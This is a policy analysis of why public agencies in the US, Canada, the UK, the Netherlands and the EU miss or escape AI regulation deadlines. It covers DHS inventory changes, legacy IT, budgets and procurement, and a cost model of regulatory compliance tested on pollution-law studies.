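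DHS missed the April deadline for its AI inventory update and posted it in July. The update filled in most of the missing safeguard fields, but it also reclassified several systems so that the rules no longer applied to them. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes the changes. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason and erased the safeguard information it had already published. ICE moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot", although it had been operational since September 2025, and deleted its safeguard fields. However, the Transportation Security Administration moved a screening tool into the high-impact group, and DHS explained in writing why it had downgraded a visa database.

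ICE also retired two high-impact tools, the "Hurricane Score" and the résumé tool. Since February 2019, the score had rated people with open immigration cases from one to five by how likely they were to disappear. The résumé tool had lasted only a few months. DHS gave no reason for either decision, so it is unclear whether the deadline played a part. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the score hadn't helped ICE much.

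For Anex-Ries, the most important question is what happened between April and July. On 3 April, DHS should have stopped using any system whose safeguards were still missing. If DHS finished the work before the deadline and published it late, it broke only a reporting rule. If it finished in June and kept the systems running in the meantime, it gave itself about two extra months. The list doesn't record when each safeguard was completed, so nobody outside the department can tell which happened.

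The argument over what counts as high-impact is sharpest in the case of ELITE, a tool that the software company Palantir built for ICE. DHS put it in the exempt group, reasoning that it only extracts and standardises addresses from records such as warrants, and that officers then check the addresses. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) cites press reports and sworn testimony from officers indicating that ICE also uses the tool to find areas with many potential deportation targets. If so, ELITE influences where raids happen, and "normalized address data" is a poor description of its effect.

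*The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude 2026), an opinion piece by an analyst at the legal group Democracy Forward, argues that DHS relies on a fallacy when it cites human review as a reason not to classify tools as high-impact. OMB's memo supports part of that argument, since it allows a system to be high-impact with or without human oversight. But it also requires the AI's output to be a *principal* basis for the decision. An officer who checks every address can truthfully call the AI a minor input, even if that officer would never have looked at the address without it. The memo has no test for whether the output is a principal basis in such a case.

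Two 2026 reviews of DHS's AI inventory seem to contradict each other. In February, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, concluded that DHS's January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). GAO had found in 2023 that 15 of 20 agencies' inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. In October 2026, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, on the law and policy site Just Security, that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's own minimal standards of transparency.

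GAO checked whether the required information was there, while Levinson-Waldman and Stafford asked whether the public could learn anything from it about a system's risks. The updated entry for Mobile Fortify shows how both reviews can be right. DHS answered the question about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights, so an auditor checking for an answer would find one. But the answer was that DHS had established "sufficient monitoring protocols", with no results or error rate. According to the same entry, ICE doesn't test or evaluate the face-matching models itself, because Customs and Border Protection runs them.

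A complete form doesn't show that the list includes every AI use. An earlier audit by the DHS inspector general found 66 AI uses on the department's internal list that it had left off the public one without a formal justification, according to EconoTimes. The FBI's head of AI has said the bureau has 139 approved uses, more than double the number of its public entries, according to FedScoop's *AI use case inventory* coverage.

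In a directive that took effect in September 2026, DHS gave its chief AI officer the power to waive any of the department's own AI requirements, including its outright prohibitions, as long as the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) that such a waiver needs no independent review, public notice or expiry date. OMB's rules on annual recertification still formally bind DHS when it waives one of OMB's safeguards, but they don't obviously cover waivers of prohibitions that appear only in the department's directive.

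### Why agencies published more than before

Agencies complied far less often with AI mandates issued before 2024. A 2022 Stanford study found that nearly half of federal agencies had not published an AI inventory. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) compared a 2019 order with M-24-10. Only 5 of the 40 agencies covered by the 2019 order (12%) published the AI plan it required. Under M-24-10, 30 of 35 agencies (86%) published either a plan or a statement that they used no AI.

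The comparison makes the newer memo look more successful than it was, because the 35 are all large: the 24 biggest departments and agencies and 11 other bodies with at least 1,000 employees. Of all 266 federal agencies that Wang and colleagues examined, 55 (about 21%) had published a plan or statement by October 2024. Large agencies did still improve. All 24 of the biggest published one, 19 of them on time and the other five within weeks. Of the 11 other large bodies, three published on time, three were late and five hadn't published.

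That punctuality suggests that deadlines matter even when agencies miss them slightly. It is weaker evidence about deadlines for risky systems, because writing a plan is much easier than testing a model that somebody else built. The same agencies that published plans in September still needed extensions in December.

In 2024 the White House relied on named officers, public lists and the threat of shutting down AI systems, and these probably worked on different parts of the problem. The threat can't explain the 86%, since no agency risked losing anything by failing to publish a plan. It does help explain the extensions, because agencies would not have prepared 206 written justifications for ignoring a rule they expected to have no effect.

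Named officers are a better explanation for the plans. All 24 of the biggest agencies and nine of the other 11 had publicly named a chief AI officer, so the White House knew whom to contact. Many of these officers had little capacity to do more than respond. Of the publicly named officers, 89% also held another senior post. Excluding the Department of Defense, which requested far more, the agencies that asked Congress to fund the role requested $270,000 on average. That might pay for a couple of staff, who could write a plan but couldn't test dozens of systems.

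Public lists of AI uses let outsiders check whether agencies were meeting the deadlines. The lists date from a 2020 executive order, but for 2024 OMB made them easier for researchers and reporters to check by telling agencies to publish them at a consistent web address and identify the systems that affected rights or safety. At DHS the list grew from 67 uses in 2023 to 158 active ones under the first deadline, according to Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*. Without the lists, nobody outside DHS would have known that it had turned the licence plate reader back into a pilot. But publicity didn't stop DHS from making the change, and FedScoop's reporting on April 2026 gives no example of OMB ordering an agency to switch off a late system.

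If one of the three deserves most of the credit, it should be the combination of a named officer and a more uniform public list, because agencies best met the duties it covers. The shutdown threat probably had more force in 2024, when agencies applied for permission to be late, than in 2026, when five departments were late without publishing any explanation.

### Canada's permanent exemption

Canada has had binding rules on automated decisions for longer than the United States and treats old systems differently. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires about 97 federal institutions to assess each system's effects, tell people about it, check its quality and offer a way to challenge decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* limits these duties to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and to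 older ones that they significantly modify. If a Canadian department had been running the Hurricane Score, it could have kept the system outside the directive indefinitely by not significantly modifying it.

The guide is more useful than the EU's AI Act on what counts as a significant change. A department must treat an old system as new if it upgrades the system's analytical abilities, applies it to a different group of people or uses it for another service. Routine maintenance, security patches and a move to cloud hosting don't count, and neither does retraining unless it significantly affects how the system works. The EU welfare office unsure whether retraining its model on last year's claims would end its grace period would at least have this test to start from if it were in Canada. The guide also covers the case where one department gives its system to another for use in a different service,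 whereas the EU's type-and-model rule lets a later buyer inherit the grace period.

Departments would also find it harder to escape the Canadian rules by relabelling a system, because the rules cover any system that makes or assists an administrative decision at any stage, even if an officer makes the final decision. The guide's examples include résumé screening and tools that match data from several sources and present the result to an officer. A Canadian equivalent of ELITE would probably be covered, unless the department could treat it as a national security system. The rules also cover pilots whose output affects real people. Canada's rules leave a gap for systems from before 2020, while the US gap depends on how a system is labelled. Which gap is worse depends on how many of the pre-2020 systems are still running.

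Canada does set deadlines for systems already under the directive. When the government revised the rules in 2023 and again in 2025, it gave existing systems a one-year grace period to meet the new version, compared with the EU's 32 months. The second of those years ended on 24 June 2026, and it is not yet known whether departments met the deadline. The American experience gives two reasons for caution. Agencies there needed sixteen months more than the first deadline allowed, and they were under a rule requiring them to stop using late systems. The Canadian guide has no equivalent rule, though it does have a procedure for requesting exceptions, which starts with a senior official's approval and ends at a government-wide review board.

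The guide tells departments to produce a new or updated impact assessment when they significantly modify a system, and the directive requires them to report publicly. After June 2026, outsiders can look for these assessments, except on the grandfathered systems, which don't need one.

### Disclosure without a shutdown rule

Australia, Britain and the Netherlands have focused on telling the public how their agencies use AI and other algorithms. Australia's policy on AI in government took effect on 1 September 2024 and gave agencies 90 days to name a responsible official and six months to publish a statement on how they use AI. Britain made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing a public body's algorithms, mandatory for central departments in February 2024. In January 2025, the standard's public site held 33 records. The Netherlands opened a national algorithm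 register in December 2022, with no legal duty to use it at first.

These schemes resemble the American lists but lack the American threat, so an agency that misses a deadline publishes nothing and can keep using its algorithm. Agencies could finish the Australian tasks in months, which is a reason to give such tasks short deadlines and set them separately from harder ones, such as testing for bias. The British count is a poor sign, although it doesn't show how many algorithms departments should have recorded by then.

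### The missing comparison

None of these deadlines applied to private companies, so they can't show whether public bodies are slower than firms. A bank told to assess 145 AI systems in eight months might also have asked for another year. The American record does show that public bodies can get different results under the same rules. Veterans Affairs and DHS were subject to the same two memos and the same final deadline, and together they had most of the systems affecting rights or safety in 2024. Veterans Affairs reported full safeguards in April 2026, while DHS published its update three months late. Both are very large, so size doesn't explain the difference. Shutdowns may explain some of it, and so may Veterans Affairs hospitals' experience of testing medical tools, which began long before those tools were called AI.

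It is also impossible to tell from the record what agencies would have done with a shorter or longer period, because OMB changed both the deadline and the rules for all of them at once. The EU will offer a better test of whether public bodies lag behind private companies. From December 2027, regulators there will be able to compare how ministries and banks handle new high-risk systems. They won't be able to do the same for old systems, because banks have no deadline for those.

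## Why public agencies are slow to change their technology

Many American agencies missed their AI deadlines, but that alone doesn't show whether they could have moved faster. Auditors have better evidence, because they have spent years studying why public bodies take so long to replace ordinary software.

The best argument for giving agencies more time is that they usually have to finish one step before starting the next. Suppose a city's welfare office discovers in January 2028 that its software can't keep the logs that the AI Act requires. The council has already fixed the 2028 budget, so the office asks for money for 2029. It can't sign a contract until it has the money, and the tender takes most of that year. The new supplier then needs a year to move the records across and run both systems side by side. The office finishes in early 2031, after the August 2030 deadline, even with no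 idle time between steps. I have invented these durations. A bank could move faster, because its board could approve the money in a week and work could start while its lawyers were still negotiating.

### Old core systems

In 2025 GAO, the congressional auditor, asked the 24 largest agencies which of their old systems most needed replacing, and from 69 systems it picked the 11 most in need of replacement. According to GAO's *Information Technology* (2025), these 11 are between 23 and 60 years old. Eight use outdated programming languages, four have hardware or software that no manufacturer still supports, and seven have known security weaknesses. The two at the Treasury, aged 51 and 59, use assembly code and COBOL, a business language from 1959, both of which fewer and fewer people know how to maintain.

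An AI scoring model usually takes its data from an older system and passes its result to another. If the law requires a record of every time a caseworker overrules a score, engineers may have to alter payment software whose programmers retired long ago. In Britain, staff who handle online applications for Pension Credit, a benefit for poorer pensioners, retype the details into several old systems, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025). A log in one of those systems wouldn't show what happened in the others.

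Missing records add to the delay. About 15% of the public bodies in the British review couldn't estimate how much of their technology was out of date. In May 2026 the same department told MPs that it couldn't produce a ranked list of old systems across government, partly because its 2024 data was incomplete, according to a summary of the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026).

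Agencies are slow to replace systems even when everybody agrees that it's urgent. GAO named ten critical systems in 2019, and by February 2025 agencies had replaced three. They expected to finish four more within a few years and two in five years or more, and had no date for the last. If the welfare office's model depended on a system like that, 32 months would be far too short. But GAO deliberately chose the worst cases, so its figures don't represent a typical office with a five-year-old scoring product.

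Waiting can also make the work harder, because the people who understand old systems leave. In 2024 the Dutch Tax Authority needed to replace almost half its employees within the next five years, partly because of retirement, according to NL Times' *Dutch gov't overambitious; Budgets for social probelms often unused* (2024). An agency that puts off a repair for three years may have fewer people who can read the code when it starts.

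### Budgets that run year by year

Agencies spend most of their technology money on keeping existing systems running. American agencies typically report spending about 80% of it this way, according to GAO. In Britain the figure is 70–85% at some of the largest bodies, including the benefits department and NHS England, which runs the health service.

Half the respondents to the British survey said that money for repairing old systems frequently goes to something else. For example, the agency that licenses drivers and vehicles postponed work on one of its riskiest systems because it needed the money to carry out an urgent change in the law. An AI law without its own funding could likewise lead agencies to take money from the repairs they need in order to comply.

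British officials find it easier to get capital, which pays for new projects, than operating money, which pays for staff and subscriptions. Less than half of the new digital funding in the 2020 and 2021 spending reviews was operating money, compared with a benchmark of 78%. Most of the lasting costs of complying with an AI law, such as monitoring errors and having people review decisions, are operating costs. An office might therefore find it easier to get money for a new model than to get money to pay someone to check its existing one.

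The British government's 2022 to 2025 roadmap promised plans for repairing its 72 highest-risk old systems. In March 2025, 21 of them still had no repair funding, according to *Use of AI in Government* (2025), a report by the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who scrutinise public spending. The share of old technology in central government also rose, from 26% in 2023 to 28% in 2024. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that agencies mainly need more time.

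The UK government still can't say how much it spends on digital projects each year because its financial systems don't produce the figures, according to the UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). The government has promised an action plan for a taskforce on old systems by the end of 2026, but it had already abolished the department that wrote the 2025 review.

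### Contracts and suppliers

Procurement law makes public bodies advertise contracts and treat bidders equally, which protects taxpayers but makes changing supplier slow. Public bodies also can't always manage suppliers well after the tender. Only 28% of leaders in the British survey thought their organisation had enough people to monitor suppliers and push them to perform.

Local councils have the least bargaining power. They buy software for children's social care from three main providers and use each system for a median of ten years. The review concluded that these providers have little reason to improve their products. If one of them declined to explain how it had trained a risk model, a council could threaten to leave, but it would have to switch to one of the other two and replace its whole system.

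Central government can have the same difficulty on a larger scale. In June 2026 a House of Commons committee urged ministers to use a 2027 break clause in the NHS's data platform contract with Palantir, according to the UK Parliament's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026). By October the government had neither agreed nor refused. A customer that misses a break date may wait years for the next one, so when complying with a law depends on the supplier, the contract's dates can matter more than the legal deadline.

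### Specialists and small councils

About half of the British civil service's recruitment campaigns for digital and data staff failed in 2024, up from 22% in 2019. Technical architects, who design how systems fit together, earn about £30,000 a year less in the civil service than in the private sector. The gap for software developers is much smaller, about 10%, so pay doesn't explain every vacancy. Of 87 public bodies that answered a survey by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor, 70% called hiring and keeping people with AI skills a barrier to using AI.

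Departments fill the gaps with contractors, who cost about £182,000 a year each, compared with £61,000 for a permanent employee. Headcount limits are part of the reason, since managers often find it easier to get approval for a contractor than for a civil servant. When a contractor leaves, the department loses much of what that person knew about the system.

Changing technology is hardest for small municipalities. In British local government, only 2% of staff work in digital and data roles, half the benchmark for comparable governments. At that rate, a town with 300 employees would have six such people, who would also have to look after the website, the phones and the tax software. In a separate survey of 76 councils, only 39% had a dedicated budget for new digital systems. According to the review, reliance on outside suppliers also makes it hard for councils to check compliance with data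 protection and equality law. Those rules already apply, and the AI Act requires the same kind of checking.

### Services that can't stop

Tax and benefits offices can't stop work for a month while they replace their software. According to the National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems*, which quotes GAO, many processes at the US tax agency depend directly or indirectly on a single old source of taxpayer data. Engineers replacing it would have to run the new system alongside the old one on the same cases and compare the results before switching over. Rushing this work is risky because failures hurt people. Even when nobody was changing the system, a failure in May 2024 left half a million British families without a Child Benefit payment.

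This is a strong reason for caution with core payment systems, but a weaker one for a model that only advises, because an office can often turn off the model and keep paying claims. Turning it off has risks too. The Dutch Social Insurance Bank withdrew an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, and the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) describes the risks as more manual work for staff and fewer warnings of possible misuse. An office could accept that for six months if it had spare caseworkers, but not if it had bought the model because it was short of them.

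### Which duties extra time helps with

These obstacles don't affect every duty in an AI law equally. For example, an office can write a notice to applicants without changing a 50-year-old mainframe. The table groups the main duties by what delays agencies in meeting them.

| Duty | What holds an agency up | What extra time does |
|---|---|---|
| Tell applicants, list the systems in use, name a supervisor, describe who could suffer harm and how to complain | Staff hours and priorities | Very little after the first few months |
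| Show how the provider chose its training data and tested for errors | The contract and the provider's willingness | Helps if the contract comes up for renewal in that time |
| Add logs or an override, repair or replace the model | Engineers, money and links to old systems | Helps if the agency has a plan and the money |
| Have people review decisions and monitor results | Payroll | Nothing, because the cost returns every year |

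*Focus on AI in central government* (2024), by the Netherlands Court of Audit, found that Dutch public bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of their 433 AI systems and had put only 5% in the national register. A shortage of time probably doesn't explain this at most of the 70 organisations, because 88% of them had no more than three systems each, which a small agency could assess in a few weeks. But those organisations together held fewer than 190 of the systems, so a few heavy users had more than half and may account for most of the missing assessments. Also, 167 of the 433 systems were still experiments, for which an agency might reasonably do less. The auditors also found that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk, which would explain the missing assessments at least as well as a shortage of time.

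The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) found the same problem outside AI. Its 2025 presentation to the Dutch Senate, *Onderzoek naar de digitale rijksoverheid*, reports that the government had not assessed the risks of two-thirds of its cloud use.

A longer grace period can help councils get evidence from suppliers, because more of their contracts come up for replacement before it ends. If councils replace a system every ten years and their replacement dates are spread evenly, about 27% will reach one during the 32 months that the AI Act gives public legacy systems. They can write the new duties into the next contract. The other 73% must renegotiate mid-contract, pay extra or go without the evidence. The share that reaches a replacement date rises to 60% if the count starts in August 2024, when the Act entered into force. So most of the benefit goes to councils that started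 putting AI clauses into new contracts as soon as the law passed, and those that renew on the old terms get none.

The case for more time is strongest for the duty to rebuild, since nobody can replace a core system in a few months, but agencies have to put that time into a plan. Only three of the 11 systems on GAO's 2025 list had a complete plan, with milestones, a description of the work and a decision on what would happen to the old system. Defense and Energy had no plan for theirs. Agencies said work was already under way on seven of the eight systems without a complete plan. GAO first recommended nearly a decade ago that OMB direct agencies to identify the systems they need to replace, and OMB still hadn't done so in 2025. If an agency has no plan, moving its deadline from 2030 to 2032 would probably only delay its failure to comply by two years.

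Agencies' preparation for quantum computers shows what can happen when a deadline is distant. A powerful enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that governments use now. In 2022 OMB told agencies to prepare, and GAO later checked three steps: listing the systems with vulnerable encryption, working out the cost of changing them and testing the replacements. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) reports that none of the 24 agencies had fully addressed all three when the audit ended in September 2025. FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026) reports that only one had fully addressed any of them. Most agencies' lists left out some of their most important systems.

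These are the country's biggest and best-funded agencies, and about three years wasn't enough for them to finish preparing, let alone make the change, which is a fair argument for longer grace periods. One department has more than four million devices on its unclassified networks, and finding every use of encryption on them is much harder than listing AI tools. But GAO attributed the failures to a lack of expertise, procedures and plans, which agencies don't acquire by waiting. In June 2026, OMB issued new instructions telling agencies to produce migration plans by the end of October, so it also seems to have decided that they needed a nearer date.

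Human review adds a staffing cost in every year that a model runs. Suppose a welfare office decides 20,000 claims a year and a caseworker needs 15 minutes to check each score properly. The checks would take 5,000 hours a year, or about three full-time jobs. If the office can't pay for those jobs in 2028, moving the deadline to 2030 won't help unless its budget rises.

In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said that cuts to staff and contract support had made keeping a person in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted AI agents to have minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. He was talking about agents generally, with an emphasis on network security, so his remark is weak evidence about benefit decisions. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection at the same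 event favoured human review. But if more managers come to agree with Rojas, agencies will want an exemption from the duty to keep a person in the loop rather than a later deadline for it.

### Banks, insurers and small firms

Private firms have old systems too. According to the British review, companies in heavily regulated industries spend 67–70% of their technology budgets on upkeep. That leaves 30–33% for improvements, compared with 15–30% at the benefits department and NHS England. The gap in staffing is wider, with digital and data specialists making up about 5% of the British civil service, compared with 8–12% of staff in utilities, telecoms and financial services.

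These comparisons could be wrong in either direction. A minister commissioned the review to support a programme of reform, so there was little incentive to flatter the public sector. Its benchmarks come largely from commercial research firms. *Rewiring the state*, by MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (2026), cites the review's estimate that digitisation could save £45 billion a year as an example of hype. However, government defines old technology more narrowly than most companies do, so the true gap may be wider than the figures suggest.

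Public bodies also differ more than averages show. Old technology makes up 10% of systems in some central government organisations and 60% in others. At the Met Office (the national weather service) and the Office for National Statistics, 15% or more of staff are digital specialists, a higher share than in the private industries in the comparison. A rule that gives every public authority extra time because of limited capacity would also give it to bodies with many digital specialists, such as the Met Office.

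The review has no benchmark for small private firms, which are the most important comparison for a small town. Even if a recruitment agency with 15 employees that uses AI to screen applicants had the same share of technical staff as a big bank, it would have only one or two technical people, and quite possibly it has none. Like the town, it buys a standard product from a much larger supplier and can't negotiate the terms. If weak capacity justifies more time, the recruitment agency has as good a claim as the town and a better one than a national tax authority.

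Government's problems with old software, scarce specialists and dependence on suppliers differ from those of business mostly in degree. But agencies also face some constraints that companies don't. A company can borrow to pay for an urgent replacement or raise a salary to keep an engineer, while an agency generally needs permission from a legislature or a finance ministry. A company can also drop a product that costs too much to bring into line with the law, but a welfare office that stops using a model still has to handle claims.

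The state itself set many of these limits, however. Parliament sets the budgets, ministers approve the pay scales, and the government writes the procurement rules. A national government that can't hire AI specialists at its current salaries can raise those salaries, so a staff shortage is a weaker excuse for a ministry than for a bank that has already offered the market rate. It is a much better excuse for a town, because others set the town's limits. On capacity alone, it therefore seems odd that the AI Act sets an end date for the grace period on a town's old systems but none for a large bank's, since the bank could more easily afford the work.

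## How a longer grace period changes what an agency does

An agency with few engineers and old software can still meet a deadline if its managers prioritize the work. A later deadline gives them more time to comply, but also a reason to give the work lower priority. Which effect is stronger depends partly on what the agency loses by complying late or not at all.

### The cost of complying and the cost of violating

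Theories of regulation mostly assume that the regulated organisation is a company trying to make a profit. Two American political scientists, Konisky and Teodoro, in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, adapted the theory to public bodies. In their model, an organisation complies when the net cost of complying is lower than the expected net cost of violating the rule. They state this in words, but it can also be written as an inequality:

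D + I < p × (1 − a) × F + R

| Term | Meaning | Agency compared with a similar firm |
|---|---|---|
| D | Direct cost of the equipment, staff and procedures the rule requires | Same |
| I | Indirect cost of getting the money and approval for D | Higher |
| p | Chance that the regulator penalises a violation | Lower |
| a | Chance that the violator gets the penalty overturned | Higher |
| F | Size of the penalty | Same |
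| R | Other losses, such as customers who leave or a lower share price | Lower |

Agencies pay more to comply because they have to get the money through politics. A company can usually raise its prices to cover a new rule, since its competitors must follow the same rule. The head of a public agency has to persuade elected politicians to raise taxes or fees, or to cut something else. On Konisky and Teodoro's account, an agency is therefore short of engineers largely because its managers find it hard to get the money to hire them, so weak capacity isn't a fixed trait of public bodies.

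Agencies face weaker consequences than companies for breaking a rule. A regulator may depend on the agency's services or see its managers as fellow public servants, and a fine takes money from the same public that the regulator works for. Regulators can rarely close an agency. Agencies also have allies in the legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US government, lost a series of disputes with regulators and courts over environmental law while building the Tellico Dam, but Congress granted an exemption and the authority finished the dam.

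These differences can lead the two to opposite decisions. Suppose, with invented figures, that the welfare office and the bank each want to launch a new high-risk model in 2028, when both must comply from the first day. Complying costs each of them €400,000 directly, and the possible fine is €2 million. The bank spends another €20,000 on getting approval, has a 30% chance of a fine and a 10% chance of overturning it, and would lose €100,000 in business if the violation became known. It compares €420,000 for complying with €640,000 for not complying, so it complies. The office spends another €150,000 in staff time and political favours on getting approval, has a 15% chance of a fine and a 40% chance of overturning it, and has other losses of €20,000 if it doesn't comply. It compares €550,000 for complying with €200,000 for not complying, so it doesn't comply.

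Doubling the fine wouldn't change the office's decision, because €380,000 is still less than €550,000. A €400,000 grant restricted to compliance would change it, even if the office still had to spend the whole €150,000 on approvals. *Environmental Regulation*, a short policy paper by Teodoro and Konisky (2015), lists such subsidies among the possible remedies, along with stronger leadership in regulated agencies and different incentives for regulators.

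During a grace period, an agency's expected cost of violating the rule is zero, because an exempt system can't violate it. When the period ends, the agency again has to weigh that cost against the cost of complying. Extra time changes the result only if some part of compliance has become cheaper in the meantime. Otherwise the agency will face the same comparison at the later date and will probably make the same choice.

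The model covers only what researchers call calculated motivation, but many officials obey a law because it is the law. It also treats an agency as one decision-maker, whereas in a council the person who would have to explain a violation may not control the budget.

### Testing the model on pollution

Konisky and Teodoro tested two predictions: that public bodies break rules more often than similar firms, and that regulators punish public bodies less. They used American pollution law because public and private owners run the same kinds of facility under the same rules. For the Clean Air Act, they studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned about 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they studied the 4,277 water utilities that served at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. About 89% of those utilities were public.

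The regressions compared facilities in the same state and year. They controlled for a facility's size, its violations in the previous year, earlier action by regulators, and poverty, income, unemployment and ethnicity in the surrounding county. The regressions for water also controlled for the source of the supply and whether the utility bought its water from a wholesaler.

| Outcome | Public compared with private | Statistically significant? |
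|---|---|---|
| Out of compliance with clean air rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority clean air violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Drinking water monitoring violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction for a clean air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Fine for a clean air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action for a drinking water violation | 3% less likely | No |

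The absolute differences are smaller than the percentages make them sound. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals were out of compliance in a typical year, so the 9% difference is roughly one extra facility in every hundred. A public water utility had 0.02 more health violations a year than a similar private one, or one extra violation every 50 years. The gap in monitoring violations was wider, at about one extra every five or six years. A facility's past compliance mattered far more than who owned it. One that was out of compliance one year was about 52 percentage points more likely to be out of compliance the next, partly because many violations last longer than a year.

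The evidence on punishment is weaker than the evidence on violations. Only the result on fines is statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro count the drinking water result as support anyway, because their data cover almost every utility of that size rather than a sample. That isn't convincing, since full coverage doesn't show that ownership caused the gap, and they themselves say that a significance test separates real patterns from random variation. When they widened the clean air analysis to all the large facilities that report to the federal government, public ones still had more violations, but the difference was no longer significant. They attribute this to the variety among those facilities.

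The study also cannot show that a change of owner would improve a facility. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, Konisky warns against reading the study simply as a case for privatisation, which can reduce accountability and lead to overspending on infrastructure.

### Studies that disagree

The drinking water results depend on which utilities a study includes. *The effects of ownership and benchmark competition* (Wallsten and Kosec, 2008) covers every community water system in the United States from 1997 to 2003, down to systems with 25 customers, and concludes that ownership generally doesn't affect compliance. It does find differences when it splits the systems by size. *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership* (2020) uses more than 2 million violation records to compare systems within the same municipality.

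| Study | Who had more contamination or treatment violations | Who had more monitoring violations |
|---|---|---|
| Wallsten and Kosec, smaller systems | Public | Private |
| Wallsten and Kosec, larger systems | Private | Public |
| Konisky and Teodoro, at least 10,000 people served | Public | Public |
| *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership* | Public | Private |

The studies' findings on monitoring are more consistent than their conclusions suggest. Private owners seem to do worse than public owners among small systems but better among large ones, and the 2020 study probably leans towards small systems because there are so many of them. On contamination, Wallsten and Kosec's result for large systems contradicts the other two studies. Konisky and Teodoro say that the 2008 results broadly agree with theirs after accounting for differences in method, but that is true for monitoring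 and not for contamination.

The 2020 study also suggests why a missed test can be more than a paperwork problem. A utility that doesn't take a sample commits a monitoring violation, which costs little to fix, while one that takes the sample and finds contamination may have to rebuild its treatment works. State regulators issued orders for about 9% of contamination violations and 4% of monitoring violations, and a substantial number of private systems that missed a sample never sent it in later. An agency with a scoring model has a similar choice, because it has to act if it tests the model and finds bias, but has only a gap in its file if it never tests.

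Wallsten and Kosec also found that violations were rarer in counties where residents and regulators could compare several water systems. This finding may be more useful for AI policy than the one on ownership. Public lists of government AI could work the same way if they let people compare one welfare office with another, but a bare statement that safeguards exist doesn't allow that comparison.

The most direct challenge to the model comes from a study of wastewater. The economists Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson tracked 728 private and 1,787 government facilities in six American states, month by month, from 1997 to 2016. According to the University of Kansas' *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, enforcement against a government facility led to fewer violations there afterwards, while enforcement against private facilities had no significant effect. Municipal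 treatment plants exceeded their discharge limits more often than private facilities, as Konisky and Teodoro would predict, but regulators also took action against them more often. Other government facilities, such as public hospitals and power plants, had fewer discharge violations than private ones and drew less attention from regulators.

Konisky and Teodoro assumed that the usual penalties have less effect on agencies. If Earnhart and Jacobson are right, R is larger for agencies than the model supposes, perhaps because a public finding embarrasses managers in front of voters, politicians and colleagues. Both could be partly right, since agencies may be more likely to break a rule and also more likely to respond once a regulator acts. In that case, whether the regulator acts at all matters more than the size of the fine.

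### How far pollution can stand in for AI

Pollution law is the best comparison available, because public and private AI operators haven't yet had to meet the same deadline for the same kind of system. The comparison is imperfect because inspectors will find it harder to prove that a model breaks the rules. Laboratories measure bacteria and sulphur dioxide by agreed methods, but most of the European standards for testing a benefits model don't exist yet. The chance of a penalty is therefore probably lower for both public and private AI operators than for polluters.

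Raising money may also be politically harder for a welfare office, which can't charge its claimants for an audit, than for a public water utility, which can raise its bills. However, a regulator could order the office to stop using an advisory AI system while caseworkers keep deciding claims by hand, whereas no regulator can credibly threaten to shut a city's waterworks. An AI regulator therefore has a threat that the model assumes it lacks, at least for systems that an agency can do without.

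The ownership gap will probably be a different size for AI, but its causes are more likely to carry over. They come from how governments raise money and treat each other, which doesn't depend on what is being regulated.

### Fines on public bodies in the EU

The AI Act requires each member state to set rules on "to what extent" regulators may fine its public authorities (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Germany's implementing law, published on 28 July 2026, exempts them from fines, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026).

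Simmons & Simmons, a law firm, doubts that the Act allows this, because the phrase "to what extent" arguably lets a state decide how high the fines are but not whether to have any. The GDPR expressly lets states decide both. Germany exempts most public bodies from data protection fines, Ireland caps them at €1 million for authorities that don't compete with private firms, and Sweden caps them at 10 million kronor. Mondaq describes a proposed change to one country's data protection law that would allow fines on public authorities, scaled to their size and finances, but not on courts or the offices of parliament.

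The German rules give the welfare office a weaker financial incentive to comply than the bank. A bank that skips its fundamental rights impact assessment risks a fine of up to €50,000, and one that breaks its other duties for high-risk systems risks the Act's multi-million-euro fines. The office risks no fine in either case, although legislators wrote the assessment duty mainly for public bodies. In the invented example, the lack of a fine lowers the right-hand side of the office's sum from €200,000 to €20,000.

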